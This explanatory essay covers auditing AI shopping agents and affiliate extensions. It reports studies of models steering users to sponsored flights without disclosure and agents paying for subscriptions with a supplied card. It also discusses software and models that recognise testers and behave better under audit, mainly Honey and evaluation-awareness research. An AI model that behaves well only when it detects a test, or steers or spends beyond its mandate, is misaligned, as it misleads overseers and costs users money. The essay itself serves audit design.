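Some of their tests had one right answer. When the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one had a rating 0.1 higher than the rest, the older GPT-4o missed it in 72% of runs and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in none. The newer models almost never failed when told to stay within a budget or buy a particular brand. The agents made these mistakes without anyone paying to influence them, so an auditor who finds an agent overlooking a cheaper product needs to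 know how often it does that by accident.

For the rest of the study, the researchers shuffled the products and randomly changed prices, ratings, review counts and labels, in 500 arrangements per category. They then fitted a model that gives each product a score, U, made up of the separate effects of its features. The chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / Σ exp(U_k),

where the sum runs over all eight products. For GPT-4.1, a "Sponsored" label lowered the score by 0.248, which multiplies the odds of selection by 0.78. A product that the agent would otherwise pick 10% of the time falls to 8%. An "Overall Pick" label raised the same product to about 20% with GPT-4.1 and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the labels were random, better products were no more likely to carry them.

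Position had large effects too. Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, picked a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 strongly favored the left-hand column. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce these effects. The agents' bias against products labeled "Sponsored" therefore gives users limited protection, because a shop can also sell placement in its top row.

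In that experiment the agent made one choice from one page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and Arizona State University, simulates a market where customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors and exchange messages with the businesses' agents. The researchers wrote every customer's needs and every menu, so they could calculate the best possible purchase. A customer's benefit is V × F − P, where V is the value of having the need met, F is 1 if the order includes everything required and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. An agent that buys a cheap meal at a restaurant without the requested parking therefore leaves its customer worse off than if it had bought nothing.

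GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the system gave them the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary search tool, raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the order of offers mattered. Agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and usually ignored the third. The researchers attribute the losses in their market to mistakes, since no agent had a reason to work against its customer. But a provider could exploit the preference for first offers by delivering those from shops that pay it slightly earlier, and an auditor who checked only the agent's instructions would miss this.

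Planted tasks can also test whether an agent exceeds its permission. *Machine-Readable Ads* (Nitu, Mühle and Stöckl, 2025) asked agents to find and enter a sweepstake on a copy of an Austrian newspaper's website, where entry required a paid subscription. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet subscribed in all ten of their trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in seven of ten. These models are old. The result is also open to argument, because the request supplied a card number for use "if you need it", which a user might well consider permission to pay. The test would have had a clear right answer if the request had set a spending limit of zero.

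### A sponsor in the instructions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave the agent's own provider a stake in the choice, which none of the experiments with mock shops did. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants and told them that certain airlines paid the booking company commission. They encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model had two to recommend, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much as the other. The researchers chose the sponsors at random in each trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results.

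Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The average rate was 83% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the rates may no longer hold. But they varied so widely that an auditor would probably have to test each model separately.

In another experiment, the user asked to book with a specific airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative in more than 80% of trials. Across all models, an average of 65% of the responses that mentioned the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so an audit that checked only for false statements would have passed every response.

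In *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, the travel blog View from the Wing objected that the experiment mostly shows that models follow instructions, and is no evidence that ChatGPT or Grok steers its users in practice. That is correct. The experiment shows that a provider could get most of these models to steer users with a sentence or two of encouragement, but an auditor would still have to find out whether any provider has done so. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI and Microsoft both state that sponsored content should not influence their assistants' ordinary answers. A tester could check this by asking the same questions before and after a brand starts to advertise, and comparing the results with answers about similar brands that do not advertise.

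Instructions to be loyal did not always help. When Wu and colleagues told GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini to act only in the customer's interest, both recommended the sponsored flight more often in nearly every condition. Requests from users may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, found a similar tendency to recommend the sponsor, and tested four requests that a user could add. The best one reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 in the open-source models and to zero in OpenAI's. An auditor who used that wording in every test would find almost no steering, even though users who phrased their requests differently would still be steered.

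A provider can also influence the outcome before the agent ranks anything. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, separated the model that asks a shopper about her preferences from the one that recommends a product. The second model did not know which product was sponsored. A mild commercial instruction to the first model changed no choices in 40 cases. An explicit instruction to ask about the sponsored product's advantage, but not its rival's, raised the share of sponsored choices by 30 percentage points. If she were shopping for a washing machine, for example, the first model might ask whether she wants a fast spin but not whether she minds noise, and the second would base its recommendation honestly on her answer.

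Agents may also favour their own makers without a sponsor's instruction. In *The Quiet Bundling*, from the newsletter Free Systems, researchers let coding agents choose which company's software kit to use. Anthropic's Claude chose its maker's kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex almost always did. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude mostly did not. The cause could be familiarity, since a model may know its maker's tools best, but a user who pays for the wrong tool loses the same amount whatever the cause.

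Users are poor at noticing when an AI assistant steers their choices. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book using either an AI assistant or a search page, then said whether they had noticed any bias. According to Liu's summary, the researchers made a random fifth of the books sponsored, so without influence people should have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. They did so 22.4% of the time with search and 61.2% with the assistant, and most did not detect the steering.

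### Websites that nobody else had read

Some misconduct leaves a trace with no innocent explanation, so a single case can be enough to show it. In August 2025, Cloudflare looked for such a trace in a test of Perplexity, whose service answers questions from web pages. Some of Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they blocked its crawlers.

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), Cloudflare describes buying several new domains that no search engine had indexed. It gave each a robots.txt file, the standard way to ask bots to stay away from some or all pages, and disallowed every bot. It also blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the sites, Perplexity described their contents in detail.

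Cloudflare reported that after Perplexity's declared crawler was blocked, requests came from addresses outside Perplexity's published range and were labeled as coming from Chrome on a Mac. It put this undeclared traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day across its network, compared with 20 to 25 million declared requests. ChatGPT passed the same test. OpenAI's crawler read the notice and stopped, and when Cloudflare removed the notice, the crawler stopped at a block page.

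In a reply quoted by Daring Fireball (2025), Perplexity accused Cloudflare of wanting publicity and concealing its method. It claimed that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud, for Perplexity's own. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that an agent acting on a user's request is not a crawler and should be able to open whatever the user could. Fast Company Middle East noted that Perplexity did not deny bypassing robots.txt.

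The point about BrowserBase could invalidate the estimate of 3 to 6 million requests, which depended on Cloudflare recognising one company's traffic by its technical fingerprint. It weakens the test with new domains much less, because Perplexity's answers contained text from pages that had barred it, and if BrowserBase fetched those pages, it presumably did so for Perplexity. But Cloudflare did not say how many domains it used or how many questions it asked, so the test doesn't show how often this happened. Cloudflare also sells tools that block bots.

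A planted page can show that an agent ignored robots.txt, but not whether the agent had to obey it, so it can't establish whether Perplexity did anything wrong. The user has no complaint, because she asked about a page and got an answer, but the site's owner has one if robots.txt applies to agents that act for users.

Two months later, Reddit used a similar test in a lawsuit against Perplexity and three companies that it accused of scraping data. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) compared the test to marked bills in a bank robbery. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Copyrighted Posts*, Reddit says that it created a post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that Perplexity's answers reproduced it within hours. If that is accurate, the test shows both that Perplexity used the post and that the text must have come through Google. Perplexity responded, according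 to Search Engine Journal, that it summarises and cites Reddit discussions, as people do when they share links, but this does not explain how it got the post.

A tester could mark private data in the same way. If the user tells her agent that she will pay up to €587.40, a single message containing that figure at the tester's own shop is enough to show that the agent leaked it. But an agent can also reveal her budget without stating the number. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, argue that sellers can infer what a buyer would pay from the way her agent describes her and her preferences. Detecting that kind of leak again requires comparing the prices that shops quote to agents with different descriptions of the same buyer.

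### How many tasks are enough

One marked bill can prove misconduct, but no number of clean tasks can prove that there is none. They can only put a limit on how common it is. If an agent misbehaves in a share p of tasks, independently each time, the chance that n tasks in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad case sets this equal to 0.05, which gives

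n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Rate of misconduct | Tasks needed if the tester notices every case | Tasks needed if the tester notices half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

As a rule of thumb, the number of tasks needed is three divided by the failure rate, so small tests are adequate for very common failures. Genasci Smith and colleagues cite a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. At that rate, 18 tasks would be enough.

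Rare failures take much more testing to find, and they can still hurt many people. A provider whose agent passed 299 tasks without a fault could claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate was below 1%. If its users made a million purchases a month, almost 10,000 of them could still be bad. The claim would also cover only the kind of task tested. An agent that behaves well when buying washing machines may behave differently when booking flights if it operates under a different commercial arrangement with airlines.

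The formula assumes that the tester can recognise misconduct when it happens. To detect steering, she needs groups of runs large enough to compare, as in the example with 200 runs.

### Why most alarms can be false

An auditor could examine real purchases instead of planting tasks. People couldn't review them all, so a program would have to flag the suspicious ones. Suppose 1% of purchases are bad, and the program catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones.

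Out of 10,000 acts, 100 are bad. The program flags 95 of them and 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so about a third of its 293 flags are right. If only 0.1% of acts were bad, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right, even with the same error rates. Before the audit, nobody knows what share of acts are bad.

Improving the detection rate hardly helps. Even if the program caught every bad act, only 34% of its flags would be right at the 1% rate. It has to raise fewer false alarms. For 90% of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one good act in a thousand. A second check of the flagged acts would also work well if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. But two AI models that read the same misleading order confirmation may well make the same mistake, so a human reviewer or the shop's own record would be a better second check.

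These errors also matter for published experiments. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether responses hid a price or praised the sponsored flight more warmly. Their finding that no model stated false facts also depends on how many falsehoods GPT-4o would have caught. But a reader can check the main result by looking at which flight the model recommended, because the right answer was known in advance.

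A planted task avoids most of the problem with false alarms but, like Adalytics's crawlers, gives no overall rate.

### Test shops and real users

Sending an agent to buy 2,995 real washing machines at €560 each would cost almost €1.7 million before any returns. Researchers build imitation shops instead, which leave out parts of real shopping. Allouah and colleagues' shop had no product pages, so their agents never read a long description or a bad review. In Bansal and colleagues' market, neither the agents nor the businesses learned from earlier sales. *CAVEAT* (2026) uses simulated sites that steer shoppers through rankings, prices and design, but it omits some practices that real sites use. According to the paper, it probably understates the pressure on agents. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

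Another gap is the difference between the model and the product built on it. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, notes that most earlier studies sent invented questions directly to the models through a programming interface. Consumers use an app, whose provider may add its own instructions, search tool and ads. If the provider put an instruction to favour paying shops only in the app, a test through the programming interface would miss it.

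Test results can also become outdated when a model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top one when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release. Settings can matter as much as versions. In *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), position affected agents' final choices mainly when the agents were set to reason less. A provider that lowered this setting to save money could make its agent easier to steer without changing the model. Auditors would need to record the version and settings, and repeat the audit whenever either changed.

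Averages can also hide harm to particular users. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, models recommended the expensive flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Sponsors were drawn at random, so the better airline was as likely to be the cheap one as the expensive one. This counts against View from the Wing's suggestion that richer travellers might prefer a better airline.

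Suppose an agent steers only one user in ten, and raises that user's chance of buying from a paying shop by 30 percentage points. The average effect across all users is 3 points, and a test with 100 runs in each group would almost certainly fail to distinguish that from chance. If the agent picks its targets by their purchase history, a tester with a new account would see no effect, however many runs she did. She would first have to build up accounts with different histories, or persuade real users to let her repeat their requests.

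## Software that behaves better when it detects a tester

Testers who use new accounts with no purchases are easy to recognise, because those accounts don't look like a typical customer's. In December 2025, two investigators reported that Honey, PayPal's coupon-finding browser extension, checked for such accounts. It broke one of its industry's main rules for ordinary users but followed it when the user might be a tester.

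Honey is a browser extension, a small program that runs inside a browser and can read and change the pages its user visits. It offers to look for discount codes when the user reaches a shop's checkout. PayPal completed its $4 billion purchase of Honey in January 2020. Honey was investigated by Ben Edelman, a consultant who has exposed deceptive online marketing for more than two decades, and a YouTuber known as MegaLag, whose first video about Honey had reached 18 million viewers.

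### The duty to stand down

Suppose the woman with the broken washing machine does her own shopping this time. She reads a blogger's comparison of washing machines, follows the blogger's link to a shop and buys a machine for €560. The link stores a cookie, a small record in her browser, that identifies the blogger. The shop pays the blogger a commission of, say, 5%, or €28. This is called affiliate marketing. Affiliate networks, such as Rakuten Advertising and Awin, write the standard contracts and pass on the commissions.

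Most shops pay only the affiliate whose link the customer used last. An extension that opens at the checkout can nearly always be last. If the woman clicks its coupon window, its cookie replaces the blogger's, and the €28 can go to the extension's owner even if the extension found her no discount. Since 2002, networks have therefore told extensions to "stand down", which means showing no offer and claiming no commission, when another affiliate has sent the shopper.

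### What Honey checked

Edelman reports in *Honey's Dieselgate* that the extension could treat an account as a possible tester's if it was less than 30 days old or had few reward points. The extension also checked with Honey's server whether the user was on a blocklist, and looked for cookies from the dashboards, including Awin's, where affiliates and network staff log in. Honey stood down if any of these checks pointed to a tester, and otherwise showed its offer no matter who had sent the shopper.

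The title refers to Volkswagen, which programmed diesel engines to activate their emission controls only during laboratory tests.

Testers usually install an extension on a clean computer, open a new account and immediately look for violations, so a check on the account's age or points would hide violations from most of them. By October 2025, the points threshold at most shops was 65,000, worth $650 in gift cards. At a reward rate of 1% (an invented figure), a tester would have had to spend $65,000 to reach it. Edelman recalls that most of his clients gave him no budget for test purchases. If a tester did find a violation and complained, Honey could add that person to the blocklist, and the violations would stop on their account.

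PayPal might have a commercial reason to treat old customers differently from new ones, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason for a coupon finder to check whether its user has logged in to Awin's dashboard.

Honey did not always apply every check. Its settings from 2022 and 2023 include the 30-day limit for shops in Rakuten's network, but its settings from October 2025 do not include it anywhere.

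### How Edelman and MegaLag showed it

MegaLag worked out most of the scheme and asked Edelman to verify it independently. Edelman made three screen recordings. In the first, his account had few points, and Honey stood down as the rules require. In the second, he changed only the points balance, by intercepting messages from Honey's server and substituting a figure in the tens of thousands. Honey then opened its window, breaking the rule. In the third, he kept the high balance but first logged in to the affiliate dashboard of CJ, another network, and Honey stood down again. He repeated the comparison on several days and at several shops and got the same result every time.

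Edelman also captured the short reason that the extension sent to Honey's server for each decision. The reasons matched his explanation: too few points in the first recording, all checks passed in the second, and a dashboard cookie in the third. A settings file that the extension downloaded from Honey contained the abbreviations used in these reasons, as well as the thresholds. Because an extension runs on the user's computer, Edelman could also read its code, which is more than 1.5 million lines long in legible form. Honey had released one iPhone version with data that let him recover the programmers' original names in the code.

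Older copies of the settings file show that the checks existed by June 2022. VPT, a company that monitors affiliates and employs Edelman as chief scientist, had saved a copy from that month, and the Internet Archive had one from April 2023. Back then, Honey required no points at most shops and only 501 points, about $5, at shops in Rakuten's network. Edelman infers that Honey raised the threshold after MegaLag's first video, in December 2024. Based on the saved files alone, the increase could have happened at any time between April 2023 and October 2025.

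The recordings, captured messages, settings and code are consistent with each other, and Edelman published enough of each for others to check. This matters because his employer sells this kind of monitoring. Readers can correct one detail using a file he reproduces. He writes that Honey required 120,000 points at Booking.com, but in the file that number belongs to a setting for ad blockers, and the points threshold is 1,001. The error doesn't affect his main finding.

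The evidence does not show how much commission Honey took from others. In January 2026, VPT announced that it had 401 recordings of Honey failing to stand down, at 119 merchants, but we can't calculate a violation rate without the number of attempts.

### PayPal's reply and what followed

According to Hello Partner's *PayPal responds to Honey stand down allegations and Rakuten removal* (2026), PayPal said the code dated from before it bought Honey, and that it had only recently discovered the code and had since deactivated it. PayPal estimated that the code affected less than 0.1% of Honey's traffic.

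Edelman answered in *In Reply to Honey's Response* that PayPal's staff must have known about the settings, because someone had changed them years after PayPal bought Honey. Whoever edited the file presumably knew what it was for, but the file does not show how many managers knew.

The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret. Edelman took it as the share of users whom Honey treated as industry professionals, and objected that these were the people most likely to expose it. It could instead be the share of shopping trips on which Honey broke the rule. That share might well have been tiny once the threshold was $650 in rewards, but probably not in 2022, when most shops had no threshold. PayPal also said Honey supports "billions" of shopping trips a year, and 0.1% of two billion is two million.

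Rakuten expelled Honey from its network on 12 January 2026, and Impact.com, another network, suspended it four days later, according to PPC Land's *Awin confirms Honey violated affiliate policies suspends payments* (2026). Awin confirmed breaches of its policies and suspended payments. Ross wrote in *Awin Group Statement on Honey Investigation and Remediation Path* that Honey expressed regret and offered to let networks, or a third party they agreed on, inspect its source code.

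Affiliates began suing PayPal in December 2024, and in January 2026 they added the allegation that Honey stood down only when it detected a tester or auditor. PayPal disputes their claims. In June, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint* (2026) let the case go ahead. At that stage a court takes the alleged facts as true, so the order is not a finding against PayPal. The court had dismissed an earlier version of the complaint, partly because the affiliates had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions.

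### Phia's phones and desktops

Phia, an AI shopping assistant, looks for lower prices and discount codes, mainly for clothes. Edelman's reports on Phia do not describe any attempt to detect testers, but many testers would have missed its misconduct anyway.

In July 2026, Edelman described in *Forced Clicks and Stand-Down Violations by Shopping Plugin Phia* a feature that loaded Phia's affiliate link in a hidden tab when a shopper reached the cart or checkout, even if she clicked nothing. Networks forbid this practice, known as cookie stuffing. Phia's server controlled which devices ran the feature. It switched the feature on when Edelman's request identified his device as an iPhone, and off when he changed only that identification. The feature was always off for Chrome, and in Edelman's experience many affiliate testers use only desktop computers.

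Phia also failed to stand down. After Edelman followed a link from the coupon site Savings.com to Polaroid's shop, Phia made its offer even though its own records labeled the link as a competitor's.

A month later, Edelman reported two more practices in *More Phia Affiliate Misconduct*. From October 2025, Phia renewed its cookies when a shopper returned to a site. From November, on mobile devices, it claimed a commission when she closed its coupon window or tapped outside it. Once the window had opened, she could avoid giving Phia a commission only by closing the tab or browser, or turning off the phone.

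Phia first blamed a recent software release and said it had learned of the problem within the previous 24 hours. *Phoebe Gates knew Phia shopping app took credit for sales it didn’t* (Solon, Bengani and Kao, 2026) then reported internal messages from December 2025 in which Gates, one of the founders, asked staff to confirm that the automatic cookies were working. Phia replied that she was worried about a broken coupon window. It said it had removed the features on 7 July and begun reversing the affected transactions. One of its data scientists had estimated that cookie stuffing accounted for about 51% of the merchandise value Phia took credit for in June. The company called that estimate preliminary and too high, and declined to comment on Edelman's analysis. Nobody had sued Phia over these practices by mid-August, according to The Fashion Law's *New Phia Allegations Put Intent at the Center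 of Cookie Stuffing Scrutiny* (2026).

A company can have ordinary reasons to turn on a feature for one kind of device, so the iPhone setting is weaker evidence of concealment than Honey's search for dashboard cookies. But whatever the reason for the setting, a tester who used only a desktop would have found none of the forced clicks.

Timing can also hide misbehavior from testers. In *Affiliated “Close” Clicks and Traffic Laundering from CNET Shopping and PriceBlink*, Edelman found that closing CNET Shopping's window could load an affiliate link, but at most once an hour for each merchant. A tester who noticed this and immediately tried to record it with the same merchant would capture nothing. Two affiliates whom eBay sued in 2008 planted their cookies only once per internet address, and never around the headquarters of eBay and its affiliate network.

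### Who lost money

The shopper uses these tools, but her money was mostly not at stake.

| Practice | Shopper | Shop | Other referrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey or Phia takes the commission after a blogger sent the shopper | Pays the same price | Pays one commission either way | Loses the commission |
| Phia claims a commission without a click, and nobody else sent the shopper | Pays the same price | Pays for a sale it would have had anyway | Loses nothing |

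The shop also suffers in the first case if bloggers stop recommending its products because they do not get paid. Higher marketing costs may eventually raise prices for everyone, though no shopper could trace the increase to Honey.

Some users have nevertheless sued. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed a case brought by a group of UK users because they could not connect the remedy they wanted to their losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). They also failed to show that Honey had invaded their privacy. They appealed in July. In a separate case about whether Honey misled consumers, another judge let most of the claims proceed, according to Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026).

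An AI agent could do the same kind of harm. The washing-machine buyer might be happy with her purchase even though the agent's provider took a commission that belonged to the reviewer whose article the agent had read. An audit that relied on user complaints would miss this.

### What recognition does to a test

Suppose a tool misbehaves in a share p of ordinary tasks. Let r be the probability that it recognises a test and behaves well for that reason. Testers then see misconduct at the rate

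p × (1 − r).

If the tool misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises 90% of tests, testers see misconduct in only 1% of their tasks. The table shows the effect on an audit of 100 tasks.

| Share of tests recognised | Misconduct that testers see | Chance of catching at least one case in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 5% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 1% | 63% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

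A clean result is also weaker evidence when the tool can recognise tests. A run of 299 clean tests normally supports the claim that misconduct occurs less than 1% of the time. If the tool recognises 90% of tests, the same run supports only a limit of 10%. If it recognises 99%, the run puts no limit on misconduct. The tester can't work out the share of tests recognised from the clean results, because an honest tool and a tool that recognises every test give identical results.

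The table's figures are for a tool that has a separate chance of recognising each task as a test. Honey's checks applied to a whole account, which is worse for the tester. If she runs all 100 tests from one account, and the tool has a 90% chance of recognising that account, her chance of catching anything is 10% instead of 63%. If she runs ten tests from each of ten unrelated accounts, it is 49%. She would gain much more from new accounts, with different devices and histories, than from more tests on the old one.

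### When an AI model recognises the test

The provider of an AI agent could copy Honey's method. It could give the model one set of instructions for accounts that appear to belong to testers and another for everyone else, so the model would not have to recognise the testers.

A model can also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. If its training rewards careful behaviour in tidy, artificial tasks and includes few examples as cluttered as real shopping, the model might be careful only in tidy tasks. It would then behave better in a mock shop with eight products and invented brands than in a real one.

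Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best models did much better than chance, though not as well as people. Developers and outside evaluators have also seen models say partway through a task that it looked like a test. These results do not give a value for r, because a model may identify a test when asked and still behave no differently, or it may change its behavior in response to signs of a test without mentioning them.

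When people deliberately program software to hide its behaviour from testers, they leave evidence. Someone writes the condition, sets the threshold and perhaps discusses it with colleagues, as at Phia. If an agent learned the behaviour in training, nobody wrote the condition, and an auditor who read all of the company's code and messages might find nothing. She could still detect the behaviour the way Edelman tested Honey, by changing one sign of a test at a time. For example, she could have the agent make the same purchase twice, once with a card number reserved for testing and once with an ordinary one. If the agent adds an unauthorised warranty only with the ordinary card, the card number affects its behaviour.

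That experiment would not show whether anyone planned the difference. The user pays for the warranty either way, but the right response depends on the cause. If an engineer wrote the condition, the company can delete it, and a regulator might reasonably punish the company. If the model learned it, the company has to retrain the model and check that the new version hasn't learned something similar. A company that discovers the behavior and releases the model anyway has much less of an excuse than one that didn't know.

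### Should detection methods stay secret?

Honey could hide its behavior from testers because its software could recognize them. Ad verification firms keep their methods secret so that bot operators can't recognize their checks in the same way.

The Media Rating Council's warning about refused bids reflects the same concern. Platforms often combine public and secret signals in one decision, so a refusal can reveal something about the secret ones. The council sees little risk when a platform refuses only visitors on an industry list, because that decision doesn't depend on secret signals. A platform can also keep those signals secret by serving the ad and discounting it later, but an outsider can't tell this from a failure to notice the bot.

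Secrecy therefore protects poor detectors as well as good ones. Integral Ad Science told Adalytics in response that outsiders cannot accurately interpret its internal decisions, but outsiders had no way to check that claim either. The Media Rating Council's auditors can inspect a firm's code confidentially, but advertisers have to trust the auditors and the firm.

Much of this conflict would disappear if firms kept their signals secret but published their error rates. An advertiser learns a good deal from hearing that a firm missed 20% of a mixed set of test bots last quarter, while a bot operator learns little as long as the firm does not say which ones. Firms could also publish old verdicts after changing the methods behind them.

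Testers need secrecy too. Edelman published the script that falsified his points balance, which lets others repeat his test but also lets Honey guard against it. VPT says it has several ways around concealment but does not describe them all. If publishing a method raised the share of tests that a tool recognises from 50% to 90%, the chance of success in the 100-test example would fall from 99.4% to 63%. An auditor of AI agents could keep new test tasks private and publish each set once she has finished using it. Critics could then check her work, though the provider might have updated the agent by then.

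### Ways around a tool that recognises tests

Auditors can avoid the problem almost entirely by using records from people who are not testing anything. For his second report on Phia, Edelman used data from a service that observes real shopping sessions. Before November 2025, fewer than 10% of Phia sessions that reached a shopping cart included an affiliate click. After Phia began to claim commissions when people closed its window, more than half did, and at times 80% did. The share dropped below 10% again when Phia switched off both this feature and the forced clicks at checkout. If shoppers' real interest in the coupons stayed the same, at least four in five of the recorded clicks were false even when the share was 50%.

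Users of AI agents could donate their agents' messages, orders and receipts to an auditor in the same way. If 10% of donated purchases included an unauthorised fee but only 1% of matching test purchases did, the auditor would have good reason to suspect that the agent recognised about 90% of tests. The method works less well for steering, because a receipt does not list the offers the agent passed over. Volunteers may also shop differently from other people. They should hand over records after the purchase, because a program that collected records during the purchase might leave traces the agent could look for, as Honey looked for cookies.

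Inspecting code can prove intent, which shopping records rarely can. It worked on Honey because the extension's code and settings reached the user's computer. Phia's server, by contrast, could turn forced clicks on or off without changing the software on the phone. In *Code of Conduct for Affiliate Marketing Software*, Edelman and James Little of TopCashback, which pays shoppers part of its commissions, proposed, among other rules, that extensions be required to make important decisions without consulting a server. Honey's offer of its source code would also be much more useful if it included the history of the settings.

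An AI agent usually runs on its provider's servers, so an inspector would need the provider's cooperation to see the agent's instructions, the rules that decide which users get which version, and a record of changes to both. These could expose a scheme like Honey's, but they would not reveal behavior the model had learned, because the model consists of billions of numbers rather than a readable list of conditions.

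Unannounced tests need accounts that look like real customers', which take time and money to build. The PMA, a trade body for affiliate marketing, requires networks to test an extension before they approve it. An extension that obeyed the rules for an account's first 30 days could pass that test and break them afterwards. In *Honey Hiding from Testers*, Edelman (2026) suggested that networks fine Honey and spend the money on more testers, undercover devices and rewards for outsiders who find violations. For AI agents, an auditor could pay ordinary people to make test purchases from their own long-standing accounts. The auditor would also have to test the phone app, the website and any other version, or she could repeat the mistake of testing Phia only on a desktop.

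Even a small chance of being caught may deter a company if the penalty is large enough. The two affiliates that eBay sued both went to prison after it reported them to the FBI. Honey's code contains a fixed instruction to stand down on eBay's site regardless of its other settings, which Edelman attributes to eBay's reputation for enforcement. Publicity may also deter companies. Kudos, another shopping extension, had claimed commissions by default on clicks, including those meant to close its window. It turned that default off eight days after Edelman exposed Phia, and removed the feature on the day he wrote about Kudos.

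## Matching payments and action records across companies

Honey could hide its behaviour from testers, but it still had to collect commissions through affiliate networks, which kept their own records of the payments. An auditor who cannot observe a company's misconduct directly can sometimes use what accountants call reconciliation, which means comparing the company's records with those of the companies it deals with and looking for payments or actions that appear in only one set.

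Suppose the bank's buying platform logs a price of £5.00 for a thousand impressions on the recipe site and keeps 40p as its fee, leaving £4.60. The selling platform logs £4.00 coming in, keeps 50p and pays the recipe site £3.50, which matches the recipe site's books. The auditor now knows that the two platforms' records differ by 60p, but not yet whether anyone has the money.

### Following British advertisers' money

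ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020) traced payments from 15 advertisers, including Tesco and Unilever, to 12 publishers, including the Guardian and the Telegraph. The accounting firm PwC carried out the study for ISBA, which represents British advertisers. The advertisers paid for the study, and the publishers volunteered their revenue data.

Although both ends of the chain wanted to cooperate, PwC needed more than a year to get the data. Up to four companies had to approve the release of one data set for one part of one chain. The files used different date and currency formats and different names for revenue, and the selling side often lacked details that the buying platforms had recorded. PwC found 267 million impressions that these advertisers had bought from these publishers, but it could match only 31 million of them (12%) from one end of the chain to the other.

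For the matched impressions, the money went to the following places.

| Recipient | Share of advertisers' spending |
|---|---|
| Publishers | 51% |
| Unexplained | 15% |
| Ad serving, verification, data and other technology for buyers | 10% |
| Buying platforms | 8% |
| Selling platforms | 8% |
| Advertising agencies | 7% |
| Other technology for sellers | 1% |

The widely quoted figure of 51% is little evidence about the 88% of impressions that PwC couldn't match. If every impression had cost the same, publishers could have received anything from 6% to 94% of the total, based on the matched records alone. Neither extreme is plausible, but companies with tidy records may well differ from companies without them. PwC suspected that the rest of the market was worse, because the study covered well-known advertisers and publishers with contracts that disclosed fees.

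Sam Tomlinson, who led the work, later argued in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that poor data access and quality mattered more than the missing 15%, which had received most of the press coverage.

### Why unexplained money may not be stolen money

PwC calculated the unexplained part by comparing the winning bid in the buying platform's log with the gross revenue in the selling platform's log. The gap ranged from 0% to 86% of spending across supply chains, and was between 2% and 23% in most of them.

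ISBA listed several possible causes. The buying platform may have reduced the bid after the auction, a practice called bid shading, so that its log contains a price nobody paid. The two platforms may have converted dollars to pounds at different rates. Another company may have bought and resold the ad space, keeping a margin. PwC had to estimate some missing figures. A platform may have charged a fee that didn't appear in the data.

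In the bank's case, the 60p could be explained by bid shading, in which case the bank never paid it, or by a hidden fee that a platform kept without the bank's agreement. The two logs look the same either way, so the auditor would need the bank's invoice, its contract with the buying platform, and the records of any reseller to tell which happened.

PwC had somewhat better evidence about selling platforms' fees, which averaged about 14% of publishers' revenue in the data but about 12% in the contracts. An overcharge is much easier to establish here because the auditor knows who received the money and what they had agreed to charge. But PwC warned that the platforms might correct the differences when they settled their accounts.

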